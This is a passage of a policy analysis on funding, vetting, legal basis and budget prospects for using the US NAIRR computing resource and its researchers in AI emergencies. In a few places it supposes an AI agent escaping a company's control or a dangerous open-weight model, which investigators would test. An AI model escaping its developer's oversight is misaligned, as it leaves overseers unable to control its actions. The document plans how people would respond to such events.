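Pay would take longer to arrange, because the grants that the NAIRR Pilot expects researchers to bring are for other work. CISA or CAISI could contract with universities and pay only for the days it used, but the contracts would have to be signed before an emergency because negotiating them could take months. At an assumed rate of $1,500 a day, ten days' work by 20 people would cost $300,000, or about 4% of the operations center's average annual budget. The center couldn't easily pay for this itself under NSF's rules.

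Vetting would take even longer. NAIRR's reviewers check whether a team can do the research it proposes, but not whether officials can trust it with a company's secrets. Researchers can use most of the machines without being US citizens, but security clearances normally require citizenship, so some of the best researchers couldn't work on classified material. The simplest answer would be two lists. People on the longer list could test open-weight models after a basic identity check and a disclosure of their financial interests. The other, much shorter, would be for people who already have security clearances. CAISI could perhaps start with its current guest researchers.

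Lack of practice is the gap that NAIRR is best placed to close. Its annual meeting in March 2026 brought more than 600 researchers, teachers, students and computing staff to Crystal City, Virginia, across the river from Washington. CISA and CAISI could run a half-day exercise at the next one. Researchers could practice giving an official a short answer by the end of the day and saying clearly how sure they were, and officials would learn which questions the researchers could answer. The COVID-19 consortium's projects suffered from weak links to the people running the response, and the exercise would begin to build such links for AI emergencies.

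### How far research experience would carry over

The main advantage of a list is that officials would know before an emergency who could do what. They should probably also search conference papers for experts, because many good AI testers work at companies or nonprofits that have never used NAIRR. For its own users, though, NAIRR's records show who has a working account, who has recently run a large model, and on which machine. Papers don't provide this information, and having it could save days. The list would be just as useful for work on Energy Department machines or rented GPUs.

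Receiving free computing time doesn't oblige anyone to respond to an emergency, but contracts and regular test messages would largely solve this problem, and many academics would probably want to help anyway.

The researchers' lack of experience with companies' internal systems would be harder to make up for. An agent inside an AI company may use private tools, hidden instructions and monitoring software that no university researcher has seen. Outsiders usually don't know what was in the model's training data either, which makes it harder to tell whether the model has memorized something. An academic who is excellent at testing open models could spend the first few days learning how the company's system works, while the company's engineers would already know where to look.

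This inexperience would matter least with a dangerous open-weight model, because researchers would be doing much the same work as usual. If an agent escaped, they would probably be more useful in the second week than on the first day.

Companies could give academics some of the missing experience. An AI developer could invite a few people from the list to spend a week with its engineers, reviewing the logs of a past incident. None of the published Deep Partnerships projects appears to involve a developer's internal agents.

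## Whether the funding and legal basis will last

A list of experts and a set of signed agreements would help in an emergency only if NAIRR still existed and had computers to share. It has already run longer than the two years NSF first planned. But no law requires NSF to keep it going, and Congress has set aside only a small fraction of the money NAIRR's designers wanted.

### What the designers asked for

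In 2023 the NAIRR Task Force recommended that Congress spend $2.6 billion on the resource over six years, as McKenzie reported, or about $433 million a year on average. Most of it, $2.25 billion, was for computing, data and other resources. The task force wanted to spend this in rounds of $750 million every two years, so that the machines wouldn't fall far behind the state of the art. It also budgeted $55 million to $65 million a year for the operating body and $5 million a year for outside evaluation.

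Congress never adopted this plan. At the House hearing in February 2024, Representative Scott Franklin asked how lawmakers could tell whether $2.6 billion was the right amount.

### What NAIRR has received since 2024

NSF launched the pilot in fiscal year 2024, which began in October 2023. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of NSF told the same hearing that the agency was paying for it from existing resources, supplemented by gifts from companies. NSF doesn't appear to have published a total for that year or the next.

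NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which runs NAIRR, had $249 million for about 380 awards in 2025, according to *Resources and Funding Opportunites for Research and Education* (Apon, 2026). That is a rough ceiling on what the office could have spent on NAIRR that year. NAIRR's share must have been a good deal smaller, because the office also pays for research networks, software and cybersecurity. A much larger figure for NAIRR probably includes partners' gifts or the construction of Horizon, which NSF pays for from a different account.

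Congress gave NAIRR $30 million for 2026, according to the University of Colorado's summary of the final agreement. The House committee had proposed $25 million for the pilot, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025), and the Senate committee had proposed $30 million. The final amount is about 7% of the yearly average that the task force wanted. It comes out of NSF's total budget of $8.75 billion, which was slightly smaller than the year before, so Congress was mostly telling NSF how to spend money it would have received anyway.

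| Fiscal year | Set aside for NAIRR | Existing NSF budgets | Gifts from outside partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None known | Paid NSF's share of the pilot | Pledges from 25 partners at launch |
| 2025 | None known | $249 million for the whole office that runs NAIRR | 28 partners |
| 2026 | $30 million | Still pay for most of the university machines | Over 25 partners, with some large offers on pause |
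| 2027 (request) | No separate amount | 63% less than in 2025 for NSF's computing directorate | Nothing promised publicly |

The comparison with $2.6 billion is a little unfair to NSF. The task force was pricing new resources, whereas NAIRR mostly shares machines that NSF had bought through other programs, so its users get more computing than $30 million would buy. But those programs have their own users and budgets, so NAIRR's managers can't rely on the machines as much as they could if NAIRR owned them.

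The Senate committee also told NSF to brief it within 90 days of the law's passage on what a full NAIRR would need, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). NSF doesn't seem to have published any such briefing, which would have been a good opportunity to tell Congress how much emergency readiness would cost.

### The uncertain budget for 2027

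In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget to $3.96 billion, less than half of its 2026 level. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) promises to move NAIRR "beyond the pilot stage", but its chapter on AI doesn't specify an amount for NAIRR. NSF's total spending on AI would fall from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million in 2027.

The cuts would affect people more than machines. The computing directorate's spending on research infrastructure would fall by 29%, much less than the 63% cut to the directorate as a whole. NSF expects that the number of graduate students involved in its programs would fall from 40,200 in 2025 to 13,000 in 2027, and the number of postdoctoral researchers from 4,500 to 1,000. These totals cover every field of science, but they should still worry emergency planners, because officials could end up with a working supercomputer and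 far fewer people who know how to test a model on it.

The request is a poor guide to what Congress will do, though. The administration asked for almost the same amount for 2026, and Congress provided more than twice as much. For 2027, AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reports that a House committee voted 32 to 28 in May for a bill that would give NSF $7 billion, a 20% cut. In November, Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase instead. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) compares the two proposals. The government is running on temporary funding that expires on December 11, 2026, and NAIRR's amount for the year is still unsettled.

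NSF can't always spend the money Congress approves for it. For 2025, Congress provided $234 million for building major research facilities and labeled it emergency spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The president then left it out of the emergency designation he sent to Congress, so NSF couldn't use it. Horizon's construction money normally comes from this account. Congress would do better to fund any standby capacity for AI emergencies through NSF's regular budget, because a president could block emergency spending in the same way.

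### A revoked order and a plan that isn't law

In October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to start the pilot, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order. An NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot was still operating. The revocation had little effect because NSF already had the power to run the pilot without the order. It had funded shared research computers for decades and was paying for its part of the pilot from its own budget. Because NAIRR relies on NSF's existing powers, NSF could also wind it down without asking Congress to repeal anything.

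The Trump administration has since supported the program. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told agencies to "build the foundations for a lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability", according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. NSF published its call for an operations center two months later. NSF's budget requests also became more definite. In the 2026 request, it described the pilot as a proof of concept for a "potential" full NAIRR, but in the 2027 request it described the transition as something it would carry out.

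The White House's support is valuable, but the Action Plan is a policy document, so a later administration could drop it as easily as this one dropped Biden's order. The word "lean" also suggests that the White House envisions a much smaller resource than the task force did.

The award for NAIRR's operations center lasts five years, and NAIRR will have no permanent status in law unless Congress gives it one. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) nevertheless calls it permanent in its title, and Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* describes it as becoming a permanent part of NSF's work. Those descriptions fairly reflect NSF's intentions.

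### What the CREATE AI Act would change

A bipartisan group in Congress has been trying to do that since July 2023, when it introduced the first version of the CREATE AI Act. A Senate committee approved the bill in the last Congress, but it went no further. Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker introduced a new version on April 29, 2026. By June, the tracking site BillTrack50 (2026) listed two more sponsors, including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, but no action since the bill went to committee. Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so this one will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes in the next few weeks.

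The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year and put a program office in charge of it. The bill doesn't mention emergencies, but several of its provisions would affect how NAIRR could be used in one.

Employees of federal agencies and federally funded research centers could use NAIRR if they had a "demonstrable mission-need". A CAISI team testing a dangerous model should easily meet this standard. The pilot already accepts applications from agencies under a policy that NSF could change on its own, but NSF couldn't override a statute. The directors of NSF and the White House science office could also admit other kinds of organization, such as a private testing company that wouldn't otherwise qualify.

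The bill's security rules would bar people who work for or represent the governments of certain countries, including China and Russia. They would also require NAIRR to follow a 2021 presidential memorandum on protecting federally funded research and to appoint a research security contact. These rules mostly concern who the researchers are and what foreign ties they have, and wouldn't make a university machine safe enough for a company's private model weights. The bill would also encourage users to make their software open-source, which is sensible for most research but not for a tool that exploits an unpatched flaw. Investigators could presumably keep such a tool private, since the bill wouldn't require them to release it.

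The bill's fee provision may be its most useful part for emergencies. The program office could charge some users the cost of their computing, keep the money and spend it without waiting for Congress. CISA could then pay a published price for a week of tests, which might be much quicker than getting the approvals that NSF's current rules require when another agency pays. But the fee schedule would have to keep research as NAIRR's primary purpose, so a large, open-ended takeover of its machines would probably be hard to justify under the bill.

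Senator Heinrich's office, in *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, also lists a joint project with NIST on AI testbeds, which are facilities for trying out AI systems. The project would bring NAIRR closer to CAISI. The text introduced in April includes testbeds among NAIRR's resources but doesn't mention the joint project, so supporters may want to add it back.

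The bill to codify NAIRR authorizes no money. The House version, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced in 2025, would have NAIRR depend on donations from federal agencies and industry instead of new appropriations, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. That would write into law NAIRR's present reliance on donations, which is its main weakness.

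Even a bill that authorizes a large sum might not bring NAIRR much money. In 2022 Congress authorized $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2026, then provided less than half of that. The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR harder to abolish, which matters for agreements that have to last several years, but low funding could still shrink it to a website and a few machines.

### What the awards of 2026 buy

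In the summer of 2026, NSF announced three related investments totaling $218 million, but they cover different periods and only one is for NAIRR itself.

| Investment | Amount | Main purpose | Does it buy computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Operations Center | $35 million over five years | Coordination, a national website, training and support | No |
| Integrated Data Systems and Services | $83 million | Connecting scientific data with computing and AI tools | Probably very little |
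| State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs | $100 million | Wider access to computing, data and training | Probably, but the share is unknown |

The operations center's $7 million a year is about an eighth of the task force's lowest figure for an operating body. An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the money would come from the agency's normal appropriations, so it doesn't add to NSF's budget. If NSF pays for the center out of the $30 million for NAIRR, one year of work would use nearly a quarter of it. SDSC (2026), the San Diego center, described the strategy as integrating existing capabilities instead of building isolated infrastructure, which is a reasonable use of a small budget but adds no GPUs. NSF could use its 24-month review to expand the center's duties.

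The data awards, which NSF announced on July 22, are more useful for research than for emergencies. The Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin will use one award to connect data repositories with computing resources, including NAIRR, according to CHTC (2026), a research computing center at the University of Wisconsin. Investigators might eventually use the system to move large files between centers, but they would be unlikely to put a company's private logs on a network designed for sharing scientific data.

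The regional hubs are the most likely of the three to add new machines. NSF wants state and local governments, universities, companies and charities to form partnerships that expand access to computing. If half of the $100 million were spent on four-GPU servers at $120,000 each, it would buy about 1,670 GPUs, which is more than the number of comparable GPUs in the five older NAIRR systems. Partners might add to this, while the cost of buildings, power and staff would reduce it. But the GPUs would be spread across several hubs, and each hub would be another owner to negotiate with in an emergency.

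NSF is only now setting up the hubs, so this would be a good time to decide what they must provide the country in a crisis. NSF's campus computing program offers a precedent, since its grant recipients share 20% of their computing and storage with outside users, according to Apon. NSF could ask each hub to make a similar share available at short notice in an emergency. Universities have a much stronger reason to agree to that while they are applying for a grant than after they have received the money.

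The largest purchase of computing in NSF's 2027 request is $81 million to continue building the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which includes Horizon, the machine that investigators would most want to borrow. NSF doesn't label this as NAIRR money, but it could matter more for Horizon than anything Congress gives NAIRR.

### What short-term funding does to readiness

Researchers can usually work with a resource that might change in a year or two. Standby arrangements are harder to maintain because nobody knows when they will be needed, and they can stop working without anyone noticing.

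The most obvious weakness is the reliance on donations from companies. Companies that offered credits in 2024 were supporting a two-year demonstration and have no obligation to renew them for a successor program.

NSF's research computing office has also changed heads at least twice since 2020. In January 2026, Apon told researchers that Ed Walker would take over as the office's federal head, that NSF was reorganizing, and that the office's operations and support staff would change. Such changes are not unusual for a government office, but an emergency plan that depended on contacting one particular official would have failed each time.

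NSF can also end awards early. Starting in April 2025, it canceled many grants after the Department of Government Efficiency reviewed them and judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Government Executive reported that some of the grants were for AI research, including work on detecting deepfakes. A university that had promised to keep a team ready could lose the grant that pays for the team.

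The change from pilot to operations center is another danger. According to NSF's announcement, the center will take over "appropriate functions" from the pilot, which may not be all of them. Suppose the pilot's managers and a university agreed next month on a procedure for urgent access. The handover could last until September 2028, the center's award ends in 2031, and the university might replace its machine in between. At each of these points, new managers would have to know about the agreement and want to keep it.

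Careful drafting would prevent some of this. An agency could sign directly with the university that runs the machine, name NSF instead of the pilot as the other party, and allow any successor program to take over. NSF could also write the emergency duty into the award that pays for the machine, so that the duty would last as long as the award. Neither step would cost much. A test every six months would show whether the agreement still worked.

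A lapse in funding would be harder to guard against through drafting. If Congress misses the December 11 deadline, most of NSF's staff would probably have to stop work. University centers could carry on for a while with money they had already received, but they would need written approval from NSF officers to turn over a large part of a machine, and they might not be able to reach those officers. Federal law lets agencies keep some staff working to protect life and property, so NSF could recall an officer for a serious emergency. It would help to choose that officer beforehand.

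### Whether an emergency role would attract money

Supporters of NAIRR could argue that Congress would be more willing to fund it if it protected the country as well as helping scientists. Nobody seems to have made this case for AI emergencies, but supporters have made a similar one. At the 2024 hearing, Chaouki Abdallah of Georgia Tech urged long-term spending, arguing that science and AI were as critical to American security as semiconductors, for which Congress had provided $52 billion.

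NSF seems to think emergency work appeals to Congress. The highlights of its 2027 request include a rapid grant to Northern Arizona University after a 2025 wildfire threatened Roaring Springs, the only water source for Grand Canyon National Park. The university is monitoring the spring for unsafe particles. The project is a small part of NSF's work, but it is easy to explain to a member of Congress who doubts the value of basic research.

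The pandemic is stronger evidence that emergencies bring in money. Congress gave NSF an extra $76 million in 2020 and $600 million in 2021, mostly for research grants. But the money was temporary, and Congress didn't approve the first amount until March 27, 2020, a day after the COVID-19 consortium had started its first project. Funding that arrives after a crisis has begun is much less help to a program that has to prepare for one.

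Researchers have good reason to fear that the money for preparation would come out of their own budgets. In July 2026, the White House announced $5 billion for AI in science on the same day that its science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). An emergency program could likewise grow while the rest of NAIRR shrank.

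How much researchers would lose depends on the plan. The office and software platform for the proposed computing reserve would take 13% of NAIRR's $30 million each year, and researchers might reasonably object to that. Hiring 20 outside experts for ten days would take 1%, which researchers would hardly notice.

One idea from the 2024 hearing might serve both groups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that NAIRR give part of its resources each year to a few very large projects chosen by a consortium. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory agreed, saying this approach had worked well in the COVID-19 consortium. If NAIRR did this, researchers would get a large block of computing in a normal year, and an emergency could interrupt one project instead of hundreds. NAIRR's managers would have to tell applicants about that risk.

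It would be fairest for the agencies that want the help to pay for it. The 2026 spending agreement set aside at least $55 million for AI work at NIST, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, almost twice what NAIRR received. If Congress repeated that amount, less than 2% of it would cover the $1 million a year needed to keep a small group of NAIRR's experts and machines on call. CAISI would get only part of NIST's money, so Congress would probably have to add the $1 million to CAISI's budget.
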